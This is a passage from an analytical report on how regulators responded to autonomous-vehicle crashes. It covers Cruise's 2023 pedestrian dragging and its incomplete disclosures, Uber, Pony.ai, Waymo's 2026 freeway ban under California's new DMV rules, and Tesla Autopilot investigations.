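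Because of this mistake, the car did not make the emergency stop that a frontal impact would have triggered. The software treated a side impact as less serious and told the car to pull over into the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but its digital map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software did not accept the position as a place to stop.

The car stopped after 20 feet because the woman's body resisted its movement, making one wheel turn at a different speed from the others, and the software responded as it would to a mechanical problem. Otherwise it might have driven up to 100 feet. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software never identified them as part of a person.

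Exponent found no broken hardware and no software malfunction that contributed to the crash. The system worked as designed, but the design was inadequate for this situation. Other Cruise cars running the same software therefore probably had the same flaw.

Koopman puts much of the blame on the car losing track of a pedestrian it had followed for more than half a minute. This probably delayed its braking, but it explains less about the dragging. According to Exponent, the software responded to collisions with unidentified objects the same way as to collisions with people, so the error that mattered for the dragging was misjudging where she was.

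Koopman is still right more broadly that a car that may have just hit a person should wait for a human to check before it moves. A remote assistant in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already dragging the pedestrian. Koopman suggests that Cruise may have programmed its cars to pull over immediately because of the complaints about blocked streets. This is plausible, but the published version of Exponent's report does not give Cruise's reason.

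### What Cruise knew and what it told regulators

Cruise's contractors at the scene saw a trail of blood that showed the car had moved after running over the pedestrian. The company's managers learned of the dragging a few hours later. At 3:45 a.m. on October 3, Matt Wood, Cruise's director of systems integrity, posted in a chat channel with 77 employees that the car had driven forward after stopping. More than 100 people attended a 6 a.m. meeting where this was discussed, and at 6:28 a.m. staff received a 45-second video showing the whole event.

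By then Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with news reports that blamed the robotaxi and did not mention the Nissan. One executive wrote that the company was "under siege". At 6:45 a.m. senior managers discussed whether to correct their press statement, which left out the dragging, and decided not to. According to one participant, they reasoned that Cruise would lose credibility if it edited the statement.

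Cruise planned to play the full video for regulators and answer any questions. The table summarizes Quinn Emanuel's account of what each audience saw and heard on October 3.

| Audience | Video | What Cruise said about the dragging |
|---|---|---|
| Reporters | A 21-second version that ended before the dragging | That the car "came to a complete stop immediately" after hitting her |
| NHTSA | The full video, with interruptions; Cruise sent the file that afternoon | Nothing |
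| DMV and highway patrol | Disputed | Nothing explicit |
| City transport, police and fire officials | The full video, played several times without interruption | Confirmed it when officials asked |
| CPUC | None; Cruise says it offered to show the video, which the CPUC's analyst denies | Nothing |

The California DMV's order says the footage its officials saw ended when the car first stopped, and that they learned about the later movement from another government agency. Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise had probably played the full video, or tried to, over a poor internet connection. But one Cruise employee at the meeting agreed with the DMV, and a forensic check of Wood's computer was inconclusive. Quinn Emanuel interviewed 88 current and former staff and contractors but no regulators.

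At the meeting with city officials, two Cruise employees who had never seen the full video immediately noticed the car move again. One compared the moment to a "jolt of lightning". This suggests that the DMV's officials would probably have noticed it too if the video had played properly, although some Cruise staff said that officials had looked away in shock.

Cruise's staff did not tell the DMV that the car had dragged a woman along the street. Quinn Emanuel therefore called the argument over the video "beside the point". Two people told the investigators they had heard that, after the meeting, a colleague was relieved the DMV had not noticed the dragging.

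Cruise's written reports to NHTSA were also incomplete. NHTSA requires a description of what happened before, during and after a crash. Cruise's first report, submitted on October 3, ended with the collision. In a second report about a week later, Cruise said there were no updates. Cruise mentioned the dragging only in its third report, in early November, after GM had urged it to.

Quinn Emanuel attributed the omissions largely to a paralegal working with little oversight. But Koopman points out that Cruise's deputy general counsel and its communications director had both approved a draft of the first report that left out the dragging. Notes from a meeting that same morning to prepare for NHTSA show that the deputy general counsel considered the car's movement the "biggest issue candidly".

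Quinn Emanuel found no proof that anyone at Cruise had intended to mislead regulators. Its strongest argument is that Cruise sent NHTSA the full video within hours and showed it to city officials, which a company trying to hide what happened would be unlikely to do. Luu, who published detailed notes on the investigation, adds that the conduct the firm condemned is normal at technology companies, and that Cruise was probably more open than most of them. If so, Cruise followed the technology industry's habits in an industry where regulators expect companies to volunteer bad news.

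However, in November 2024 Cruise accepted responsibility for a federal charge of giving NHTSA a false record "with the intent to impede, obstruct, or influence" its investigation, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office. This goes further than Quinn Emanuel's finding, but Cruise made the admission as part of a deal to avoid prosecution, and the charge concerned its report to NHTSA, not its meeting with the DMV.

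### From suspension to closure

The dragging became public on October 6, when *Forbes* quoted a local politician who described it. On October 10 the DMV asked Cruise for complete footage. Three days later Cruise showed officials a longer video without the camera angles that showed the dragging most clearly. The officials insisted on the 45-second version, and Cruise uploaded it that day.

On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to run its commercial service and to test cars without a driver. Cruise could still test with a safety driver. By October 27 it had paused driverless operations in all its markets, although only California had ordered it to stop. Cruise told NHTSA that no new incident had prompted the pause and that it wanted to rebuild public trust.

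On November 2 Cruise recalled all 950 of its automated driving systems. It said it had developed a software update that would have kept the car still after the October 2 collision. Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, resigned later that month. Eleven employees with some involvement in briefing regulators left the company, and Cruise announced in December that it would cut 24% of its workforce.

The fines were small for a company of Cruise's size. In September 2024, NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty for the incomplete crash reports. The CPUC fined Cruise $112,500 after the company first offered $75,000, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*. A deal in the federal criminal case added $500,000. It also required Cruise to cooperate with further investigations and send prosecutors annual reports, according to Courthouse News' *Driverless car company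 admits to lying about pedestrian crash, but escapes prosecution*.

These penalties total about $2.1 million, much less than the $8 million to $12 million that Cruise reportedly agreed to pay the injured woman, according to Koopman. All of these sums are small compared with the more than $1 billion a year that GM expected to save when it stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis.

GM announced that decision on December 10, 2024, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the business. It kept Cruise's technology for use in its driver assistance system, Super Cruise. The California State Assembly's paper incorrectly dates the decision to October 2024 and incorrectly says that the DMV revoked Cruise's permit. The DMV suspended the permit, so Cruise could regain it by meeting the DMV's conditions.

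### Injury, concealment, earlier incidents or cost

The California DMV gave two reasons in its order for suspending Cruise's commercial permit. The first was that Cruise's cars might be unable to respond safely when a crash involves a pedestrian. The dragging alone would therefore have given the DMV legal grounds to act, even if Cruise had been completely open about it.

The case for stopping Cruise's cars rested on the flaw that the crash revealed. The number of injuries was much weaker evidence against the company. Cruise said this was its first crash to injure a pedestrian in more than five million miles. Waymo's comparison with human drivers implies that people have about one serious-injury crash every 4.7 million miles in the areas where Waymo operates. By that rough standard, one such crash would not show that Cruise was more dangerous than human drivers.

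The order's second reason is that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Koopman thinks this poor disclosure, rather than the crash itself, was arguably the main reason Cruise had to shut down. Quinn Emanuel similarly calls the suspension a "self-inflicted wound". The law firm's view deserves less weight here because its assignment covered Cruise's disclosures and excluded the safety of its cars.

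The regulators' reactions are better evidence. At a meeting on October 16, a DMV official accused Cruise of misleading the department. A highway patrol official later said that officials felt "punked". NHTSA, which had received the full video on October 3, responded by investigating how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians, but did not order the company to stop. However, NHTSA also complained that Cruise had not mentioned the dragging, and the DMV and NHTSA have different powers, so the comparison is inconclusive.

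The timing of the suspension does not show whether the DMV was reacting to the crash itself or to Cruise's failure to disclose all of it, because the DMV learned at about the same time that the car had dragged the woman and that Cruise had not said so. The DMV let the service continue for three weeks after the crash, but for part of that time it did not know about the dragging. Its conditions for restoring the permits covered both problems. Cruise had to identify the cause of the crash, show that it had tested a fix, and explain why it had not shared complete information at first.

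The car's behaviour alone does not easily explain the length of the shutdown. On October 3, Cruise's safety and engineering teams asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a quick fix. Vogt and the chief operating officer, Gil West, decided against it, and Vogt reportedly described the crash as an extremely rare "edge case". Yet Cruise had a software remedy within a month. If it had disclosed the dragging immediately and grounded its own cars, it might have been back on the road much sooner. That would fit Eiser and White's finding that people lose far more trust after a concealed failure to prevent harm than after an open one.

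The earlier incidents were probably not enough to cost Cruise its permits. The DMV had responded by cutting the fleet and was willing to discuss expanding it, and its suspension order does not mention them. But the incidents may have made every later stage worse. They left the DMV with few options short of suspension, since it had already cut the fleet and did not gain formal intermediate powers until 2026. They also help explain why Cruise's leaders felt under attack and focused on defending the company. If Koopman is right about why the car pulled over, the incidents also contributed to the woman's injuries.

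The suspension did not depend on GM's finances, so cost cannot explain it. Cost is a better explanation for the final closure, because GM kept funding Cruise for more than a year after the crash. But the suspension also made the business harder to justify, since Cruise spent that year without income from driverless rides while Waymo expanded. GM's stated reasons for closing Cruise, the resources needed to grow and the competition, would both have been less pressing if Cruise had stayed on the road. GM might still have given up on robotaxis without the crash, but probably not as soon.

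## Uber, Pony.ai and Waymo: other robotaxi suspensions

The Cruise case combined a severe injury, a misleading account of it and a regulator with few options short of suspension, so it cannot show how much each factor mattered. Three other cases differ on these points. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018. A Pony.ai car hit a traffic sign in 2021, and Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into freeway construction zones in 2026, but nobody was hurt in either case.

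### Uber's fatal crash in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, a self-driving Uber test car traveling at 39 mph hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. An Uber employee sat at the wheel of the car, a modified Volvo, to supervise.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot punish companies or write rules, adopted its report in November 2019. The car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, which was enough time to stop. But the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. Each time, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people who cross outside a crosswalk.

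Uber's software detected the danger only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait a second before reacting to an emergency, so that the car would not brake hard for false alarms. Uber had also disabled Volvo's emergency braking system whenever its own software was driving. In Volvo's later simulations, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

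The NTSB named the employee's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash, because she had been looking at her phone for much of the trip. It also blamed Uber's poor safety culture. The company had reduced the crew from two people to one about five months earlier, and managers rarely checked the recordings of the remaining person. Prosecutors charged the employee but not Uber, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. This fits the finding by Awad and colleagues that people tend to blame the human more when a human and a machine both make mistakes.

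Uber stopped road tests in all four of its test cities. Eight days after the crash, Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing in the state. Arizona had attracted Uber with light regulation, and the NTSB listed the state's weak oversight as a contributing factor in the crash. Uber closed its Arizona test programme in May.

Nine months after the crash, Uber resumed testing in Pittsburgh. The cars drove only on weekdays, in daylight and at up to 25 mph, with two employees in each. These limits resemble those California's regulator can now impose, although Uber proposed most of them itself.

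In a deal announced in December 2020, Uber handed its self-driving unit to Aurora, another self-driving company, and invested $400 million in Aurora. The crash only partly explains that decision. In April 2019, a year after Herzberg's death, Toyota, SoftBank and another investor had agreed to put $1 billion into the unit. By late 2020 the pandemic had reduced Uber's income from rides, and the company wanted to stop funding expensive projects. The crash delayed the technology and made its cost harder to justify, as Cruise's did, but Uber kept the unit for more than two years afterward.

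### Pony.ai's crash without injuries

In October 2021, a Pony.ai car that was testing without a driver in Fremont, California, hit a road divider and a traffic sign. According to the California State Assembly, the car crashed within 2.5 seconds of its driving software shutting down. A diagnostic check meant to make the car safer caused the crash by mistaking a tiny rounding discrepancy for a sign that the car's location estimate was wrong.

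The DMV suspended Pony.ai's driverless testing permit about three weeks later, but the company could still test with a driver at the wheel. Pony.ai corrected the code and recalled the three vehicles that had the fault, and NHTSA accepted the correction as sufficient.

There was good reason to suspend Pony.ai's permit even though the crash only damaged a sign. Every car with the same code could have shut down in traffic with nobody on board to take over, and it was luck that this one hit a sign rather than a person. Pony.ai had also held the driverless permit for only about five months, so it had no long record to weigh against the failure. The case for keeping the cars off the road became much weaker once the company had found and fixed the fault.

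In May 2022 the DMV also revoked Pony.ai's permit to test with drivers, after finding traffic violations on the drivers' records rather than a fault in the software. The California State Assembly reports that the company regained permission to test with a driver by the end of that year but has since moved its operations out of California and now runs cars in China. Pony.ai stayed in business after losing a permit in one state, whereas Cruise depended on an owner that could decide to stop funding it.

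### Why California could only suspend or revoke

When California first allowed driverless cars on its roads in 2018, the DMV gave itself only two formal sanctions. The version of its rules that took effect in April 2021, *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, let it suspend or revoke a permit. A company needed permission to add a new type of road or a new area, but the DMV had no equivalent power to remove one.

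A company needed separate DMV permits to test with a driver, test without one and run a commercial service. The DMV could therefore put a human back behind the wheel without stopping all testing by suspending only the driverless permits, as it did with Pony.ai and later Cruise. It could not order a company to keep its cars off freeways or to run half as many of them, which is why it had needed Cruise's agreement to cut its fleet.

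A regulator that has only severe sanctions may punish a minor failure too harshly, or do too little because the punishment seems excessive. California suspended all of Pony.ai's driverless testing after a crash that hurt nobody, but Cruise received no formal sanction for months of blocked streets.

### What the rules of April 2026 added

The DMV adopted new rules on April 28, 2026. Some took effect at once and others later. Under the California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the department can now restrict a permit by reducing

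- the number of cars in service each day, across the whole area of operation or in part of it;
- the area, the types of road or the weather in which the cars may drive; or
- the hours of operation.

It can also require a test driver or support worker in each car.

If the DMV finds an imminent hazard, it can impose any of these limits immediately. The company then has five days to request a hearing, which the DMV must hold within 21 days of the request, but the restriction stays in force in the meantime. To have a restriction lifted, the company must submit data on how it has dealt with the problem. The DMV must lift the restriction once it is satisfied, so it cannot keep one in place purely as punishment.

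The new rules also let the DMV suspend or revoke a commercial permit if a company gives misleading information in any submission after its application, or fails to answer a request for information. Previously, the rule on misleading information covered only the application. The DMV can still act immediately if a company misrepresents the safety of its system, which was one of its reasons for suspending Cruise.

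Companies also face new deadlines for telling officials about problems and for responding to emergencies.

| What the company must do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Connect an emergency official to remote staff | 30 seconds |
| Tell its cars to leave an area that emergency officials have closed | 2 minutes |
| Send the DMV a police notice marked for priority review | 24 hours |
| Send the DMV any other police notice of a traffic violation | 72 hours |
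| Send the DMV a report of a safety defect | The day it files the report with NHTSA |
| Report crashes to the DMV | NHTSA's deadlines |
| Report miles driven, system failures and cars stuck in traffic | Every quarter |

Police could begin issuing these notices on July 1, 2026, according to the DMV's text. The California State Assembly gives the date as January 1, before the DMV had adopted the rules. The emergency-response requirements also took effect on July 1, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*.

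After a crash, the DMV can request video and sensor data from the 30 seconds before impact. That would not have been enough in Cruise's case, because the car dragged the pedestrian after the impact. The DMV can also ask for other evidence, but its officials would need to know that something had happened after the collision.

### Test miles and software updates

A company must now drive a minimum distance before each stage of release, which the previous rules did not require. For ordinary cars, the total is 100,000 miles before a driverless commercial service can begin, half with a test driver and half without, according to the law firm Covington. For heavy trucks, the total is a million miles.

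These distances are far too short to show that severe failures are rare. A fleet that matched the human rate of about one serious-injury crash every 4.7 million miles would have only about a 2% chance of such a crash in 100,000 miles of testing. The required testing can expose common faults, such as cars that often stop in traffic, but evidence about rare faults has to come mainly from other sources.

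The DMV also requires a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe, backed by evidence from design and testing. A company needs a new safety case and another 25,000 test miles to add a type of road or an area to its permit. Ten cars averaging 50 mph for eight hours a day would cover that distance in about a week. They might encounter few construction closures, and none with an unusual layout.

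Software updates receive less scrutiny. The California DMV had proposed that companies submit a revised safety case within 10 business days of any material change to its main elements. According to the DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, it dropped this requirement after companies objected that "material" was unclear and the work would be a burden. The DMV can still request the current version, but a company can change the software that drives every car without automatically sending the DMV a new argument that it is safe, even though an update can make earlier miles much weaker evidence of safety.

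The DMV also stopped collecting reports of every takeover by a test driver, and companies must now report only those caused by a system failure. Companies had argued that many takeovers were routine, and the DMV agreed that the reports had not revealed much about safety. The change should remove many trivial cases, but it gives companies more influence over the record because they must judge whether a failure caused the takeover.

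### Waymo's freeway service

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, after years of testing there. On May 18, 2026, three weeks after California adopted its new rules, several of its cars drove into active construction zones. SFist (2026) reported that Waymo then stopped using freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami. A day earlier, it had suspended its entire service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather, after some cars drove into flooded areas.

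In June Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*) to correct how its software handled freeway construction zones. Robotaxi companies usually carry out a recall like this by updating the software rather than returning the vehicles to a workshop.

Waymo began gradually restoring freeway rides in late July (Holt, 2026, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*). Regulators still let the company expand after the May incidents. On August 14, the California Public Utilities Commission approved a passenger safety plan for a larger service area and a new vehicle, the Ojai, both of which the DMV had already approved (*Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, 2026).

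The fix did not solve the problem. Three cars entered the construction closure near Burlingame on November 5, and the next day another tried to get past California Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco.

The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways on November 11. The order covers passenger service and driverless testing, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). A DMV spokesperson told KQED that the "recurring incursions" into construction zones were an imminent hazard because workers, vehicles and equipment were present.

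The ban has no end date. To have it lifted, Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond safely to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road hazards. This is broader than proving they would now avoid the closure near Burlingame. The wider scope makes sense because the Interstate 280 incident involved police cars rather than roadworks.

The order became public only on November 17, so news coverage of the ban cannot have influenced the decision, but publicity about the incidents might have. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that a video of the car trying to pass the police had spread widely online.

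Waymo also suspended freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California's order did not apply. It said it was reviewing how its cars performed there. The precaution was reasonable because the cars shared software. It may also have helped Waymo's relations with regulators, since another incident in Arizona would have made it harder to persuade California that the problem was under control.

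Waymo still provided more than half a million passenger trips a week on city streets, and Sataua reported that it kept testing on freeways with specialists at the wheel. This testing lets Waymo collect data on construction zones with a human ready to intervene.

### Was the freeway ban proportionate?

Waymo's overall injury record covers only surface streets, so it doesn't show how safely its cars drive in closed freeway lanes where people are working. Waymo could still argue that this record is much better than human drivers' and that its cars had hurt nobody in these incidents.

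The risk to workers may be high even though no one has been hurt. If one in 50 entries into an active work zone injured a worker, there would still be about an 82% chance of 10 entries without an injury, so a short run of harmless incidents would be weak evidence of safety. These numbers are illustrative, since neither Waymo nor the DMV has published a full count of entries or an estimate of how often an entry would injure someone.

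The November incidents strengthened the DMV's case. They showed that the recall had not removed the problem, and so they weaken any assurance that the next update will. Waymo's freeway service had run for about six months before the May incidents, and for just over three months between its return and the November ones. The shorter interval does not show that the cars had become worse, because they may have driven more freeway miles in the second period.

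Better evidence could have supported a narrower restriction. For example, if Waymo had reliable information about every planned closure, the DMV might have banned its cars only from freeways with roadworks that night. But crews can move a closure or set one up in an emergency, and a car that depends on a list of closures will fail when the list is wrong. A ban on all freeways is easy to enforce and still allows most trips, though some will take longer.

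### Mass stoppages in Wuhan and San Francisco

A service can also stop without an order from a regulator, because its cars fail together. In Apollo Go's shutdown in Wuhan, unlike in the American cases, the stopping itself was the danger. Automatically halting the whole fleet would therefore be a poor response to many failures, and a company needs a way to withdraw its cars gradually.

San Francisco had a milder version in December 2025, when a power cut disabled traffic signals and many Waymo cars stopped in the road. The California State Assembly reports that the cars eventually finished their trips and returned to their depot, and that Waymo later updated them to handle blackouts better. Before the new rules, the DMV learned of immobilized cars only from social media and the news. Companies must now report whether several cars stopped at once and whether they blocked emergency vehicles.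 These details would help regulators distinguish a shared fault from unrelated breakdowns.

### Harm, repetition, candour and the regulator's powers

The table compares the four American cases. It covers the immediate restriction, not the later fate of each company.

| | Worst harm | Similar failure before | Dispute over candour | Immediate restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, 2018 | Death | None known | No | All self-driving tests in Arizona |
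| Pony.ai, 2021 | Property damage | None known | No | Driverless testing in California |
| Cruise, 2023 | Severe injury | None known | Yes | All driverless operation in California |
| Waymo, November 2026 | None | Yes, in May | No | Driverless freeway use in California |

Harm alone does not explain the severity of the response. Pony.ai lost permission to drive without a human in California after one of its cars damaged a sign, and Cruise lost the same permission after one of its cars dragged a woman along a street. Neither Pony.ai nor Waymo had hurt anyone, but Waymo kept most of its service even though its cars had failed in the same way before.

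The regulator's powers better explain that last difference. The DMV could not have barred Pony.ai from particular roads in 2021, but by 2026 it had the power to bar Waymo from freeways. The type of failure also matters. Pony.ai's software could have shut down on any road, so a restriction by road type would not have addressed the risk, whereas Waymo's failures happened on freeways, which made a freeway ban an obvious restriction. Waymo had also driven far more miles without a driver, which gave the DMV more reason to trust its cars on other roads.

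The new powers probably make formal action both milder and more likely. Under the old rules, the DMV would have had to either suspend Waymo's entire California service or ask it to stay off freeways voluntarily. Waymo had already paused freeway rides on its own in May, so a voluntary agreement seems the more likely result. The ban is stricter than an agreement because Waymo cannot end it without satisfying the DMV.

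The effect of candour is harder to isolate. Cruise is the only company of the four that regulators accused of misleading them about the incident, and its cars never returned to driverless service. But Arizona suspended Uber and California suspended Pony.ai even though both companies were open with regulators. Candour is more likely to affect how soon a service returns than whether it is suspended, because a regulator has to rely partly on the company's own data to decide whether a fix works.

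The clearest evidence about repetition comes from the two times Waymo stopped driving on freeways. Both times, the type of failure was the same, no one was injured, and California's new rules were in place. After the May incidents, Waymo returned to freeways in just over two months. After the November incidents, the DMV imposed a ban with no end date and a broad standard of proof. The DMV's spokesperson referred to a "prior restriction" in May, so the department may have been involved in the first stop too. Even so, its response became stricter when the failure recurred after a recall, although the physical harm had not increased.

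## Tesla Autopilot: many investigations and no withdrawal

California barred Waymo from its freeways after incidents that hurt nobody. Tesla, by contrast, released Autopilot in October 2015 and kept selling it for a decade, although a driver died while using it within the first year. That crash revealed design weaknesses that appeared again in later fatal crashes, but more than seven years passed before a recall addressed them.

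### The 2016 crash near Williston

On May 7, 2016, a Tesla Model S was driving on Autopilot at 74 mph near Williston, Florida, when an oncoming truck turned left across its path. The car went under the trailer, and the impact tore off its roof and killed the driver. Neither the driver nor the car had braked, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017).

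Autopilot combined cruise control, which kept a set distance from the vehicle ahead, with Autosteer, which kept the car in its lane. The car also had automatic emergency braking, which worked only if the camera and radar both detected an obstacle. NHTSA's *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017) explains that the camera software relied on images of the backs of vehicles, so it was not prepared to recognize the side of a trailer. The radar was designed to detect vehicles moving in the same direction as the Tesla. Nothing had malfunctioned, since the system was not designed to brake for crossing traffic, and neither were the systems of the other carmakers that NHTSA asked.

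The driver could have seen the truck for up to 10.4 seconds. His last recorded action, almost two minutes before the crash, was to raise the cruising speed. The NTSB could not determine why he was not watching the road. It found no evidence that he was using a phone or laptop, though damage to some devices made the examination inconclusive.

Autopilot monitored the driver's attention by sensing turning force on the steering wheel, and the weight of a hand was enough. During 37 minutes on Autopilot, it detected his hands for 25 seconds in total. Above 45 mph, it waited one to five minutes before displaying a first warning, and he could keep using Autopilot each time he touched the wheel. It displayed that warning seven times, and six of those times he touched the wheel only after a chime sounded.

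The NTSB concluded that steering force is a poor measure of attention, because a driver can hold the wheel without looking at the road. It also criticized Tesla for letting drivers use Autopilot outside the conditions it was designed for. According to the owner's manual, Autosteer was for highways with entrance and exit ramps. The car had data on the type of road, but still let the driver use Autosteer where trucks could cross.

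The NTSB named the truck driver's failure to give way and the Tesla driver's "overreliance on vehicle automation" as probable causes, and Autopilot's design as a contributing factor. It recommended that carmakers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for and find a better way to monitor drivers' attention.

Tesla had already changed the warnings in September 2016. At highway speeds, the first warning appeared after two minutes without hands on the wheel, or three minutes if the car was following another vehicle. After three warnings, drivers lost Autosteer for an hour or until they restarted the car. These limits were still looser than a United Nations rule, then about to take effect, that required a warning after 15 seconds. Drivers could still use Autopilot on any road with adequate lane markings.

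### A near repeat in Delray Beach

On March 1, 2019, a Tesla Model 3 travelling at 69 mph on Autopilot hit the side of a truck that was crossing a highway in Delray Beach, Florida. The car's driver did not brake or steer away, and he died when the car went under the trailer, as in Williston. NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* again blames the truck driver's failure to give way and the car driver's overreliance on automation. This time, it also cites Tesla's failure to restrict where drivers could use Autopilot and NHTSA's failure to develop a way of checking such restrictions.

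FenderBender's *Third Fatal Tesla Crash Under Investigation* (2019) reports that the driver switched on Autopilot only about 10 seconds before the crash. Levin (2019) reported that he apparently was not steering during the last eight seconds, so even the United Nations rule's 15-second limit would not have triggered a warning. A camera that tracked his eyes might have reacted sooner, but making Autopilot unavailable on a road with crossing trucks would have been the surest protection.

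Between these two crashes, in March 2018, Autopilot steered a Tesla out of its lane and into a concrete barrier in Mountain View, California, killing the driver, an Apple engineer. The NTSB found that he had probably been distracted by a game on his phone and that he had relied too much on Autopilot.

Fortune (2019) reported that Tesla had not replied to the NTSB's 2017 recommendations by September 2019, while other carmakers with similar systems had given acceptable responses. The NTSB could only repeat its advice. In 2020 its chairman urged NHTSA to make sure companies took corrective action, according to Fortune (2020).

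### From no defect to a recall

NHTSA can seek a recall if a defect creates an unreasonable risk to safety. Under a 1975 court ruling in a case against General Motors, this can include risks from misuse by owners if that misuse is reasonably foreseeable. A carmaker therefore cannot defend a design simply by pointing out that a driver ignored the manual.

NHTSA considered this test after the Williston crash. It found that Tesla's engineers had anticipated drivers who stopped paying attention or even fell asleep, and it accepted that the company's safeguards dealt with the risk. In January 2017 NHTSA closed the investigation without finding a defect, though it stated that this did not prove there was none. The decision was understandable at the time because the inquiry covered only 43,781 cars, and most of the other crashes NHTSA reviewed had left drivers less than three seconds to react.

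NHTSA opened a second investigation in 2021 after crashes at emergency scenes. When it expanded the investigation in June 2022, it knew of 16 crashes into emergency vehicles and trucks with warning signs, which had injured 15 people and killed one, according to Fortune (2022). NHTSA eventually reviewed 956 crashes in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was on. The table shows how it classified them.

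| Type of crash | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object ahead | 211 | 13 |
| Tesla lost grip on a slippery road | 145 | 0 |
| Driver unintentionally switched off Autosteer | 111 | 0 |
| Excluded: other vehicle at fault | 165 | 4 |
| Excluded: too little information | 131 | 4 |
| Excluded: unrelated, or Autopilot not fully on | 81 | 7 |
| Excluded: test version of Full Self-Driving | 75 | 1 |
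| Excluded: other | 37 | 0 |

The first three groups make up the 467 crashes that NHTSA considered relevant. Citing all 29 fatal crashes would exaggerate the case against Autopilot, but 13 is a minimum because NHTSA lacked the data to judge some of the crashes it excluded.

For 109 of the collisions with something ahead, NHTSA could estimate how long the hazard had been visible. An attentive driver could have seen it at least five seconds before impact in 59 of them, and at least ten seconds before in 19 of those. At 70 mph, a car covers more than 500 feet in five seconds. In 82% of the 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, the driver either did not brake or braked less than a second before impact. In July 2023, seven years after the Williston crash, a Tesla hit a truck that was turning across a highway in Warrenton, Virginia. It was another fatal crash that an attentive driver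 would have had time to avoid.

These drivers had met Tesla's requirements for staying engaged, which is strong evidence that the requirements were inadequate. The NTSB had already identified this weakness from one crash. The legal test had not changed since 2017, but NHTSA now had hundreds of crashes that showed how the safeguards worked in practice.

On December 12, 2023, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 vehicles, including every model with any version of Autopilot. Tesla acknowledged that the controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. According to NHTSA, the remedy was a software update meant to make warnings more effective and reduce confusion about whether Autosteer was on. Neither aim met the NTSB's recommendation to restrict Autopilot to suitable roads.

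NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024 and immediately opened another into whether the update worked. The new investigation covers misuse of Autopilot, its use on unsuitable roads, and drivers' confusion about when it is on, according to Storyfa's *Tesla Autopilot Was Uniquely Risky—and May Still Be*.

### Tesla's safety figures

Tesla argues that Autopilot prevents crashes. In its first investigation, NHTSA calculated that the rate of crashes that set off an airbag fell by almost 40% after Tesla installed Autosteer, but this does not show that Autosteer caused the fall. NHTSA counted all miles driven after installation, whether or not Autosteer was on. Only about a third of the cars had driven any miles before installation, so NHTSA was largely comparing different cars and drivers.

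Tesla also reports that its cars travel several times farther between crashes with Autopilot on than off. NHTSA notes that Tesla's crash rates typically include only crashes that set off airbags or similar devices. Airbags deploy in only 18% of police-reported crashes, so comparing such a rate with the national rate for all police-reported crashes would make an average fleet look more than five times as safe as it was.

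Comparing Teslas with Autopilot on and off avoids that problem but can favor Autopilot, because drivers are supposed to use Autosteer on highways, where cars usually go farther between crashes than on city streets. The result also depends on how the company classifies crashes that happen just after Autopilot switches off. In one part of NHTSA's review, drivers had unintentionally switched off Autosteer before 55 crashes, 43 of which happened within five seconds.

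The figures also measure the driver and the system together. When a supervising driver prevents a crash by correcting an Autopilot error, the uneventful miles that follow count in Autopilot's favour. The figures are therefore weak evidence of what would happen if the driver stopped watching.

A better comparison would match drivers, roads and weather, and include every serious crash. In 2017 the NTSB recommended that NHTSA require carmakers to report how many miles people drive with automation on. Without that information from Tesla and its competitors, outsiders cannot tell whether Autopilot has prevented more deaths than it has contributed to. Even if it has, NHTSA could still be right that better monitoring would have prevented many of the crashes it reviewed.

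### The Benavides verdict and the name Autopilot

Courts can impose costs on a company without proof that its product is more dangerous than ordinary driving. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S on Autopilot through Key Largo, Florida, when he reached down for his phone. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

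In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible. The jury ordered the company to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to ifeng's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). It thus blamed McGee more than Tesla, as study participants often blamed the driver more than the car, but still punished Tesla. The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026 and said the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

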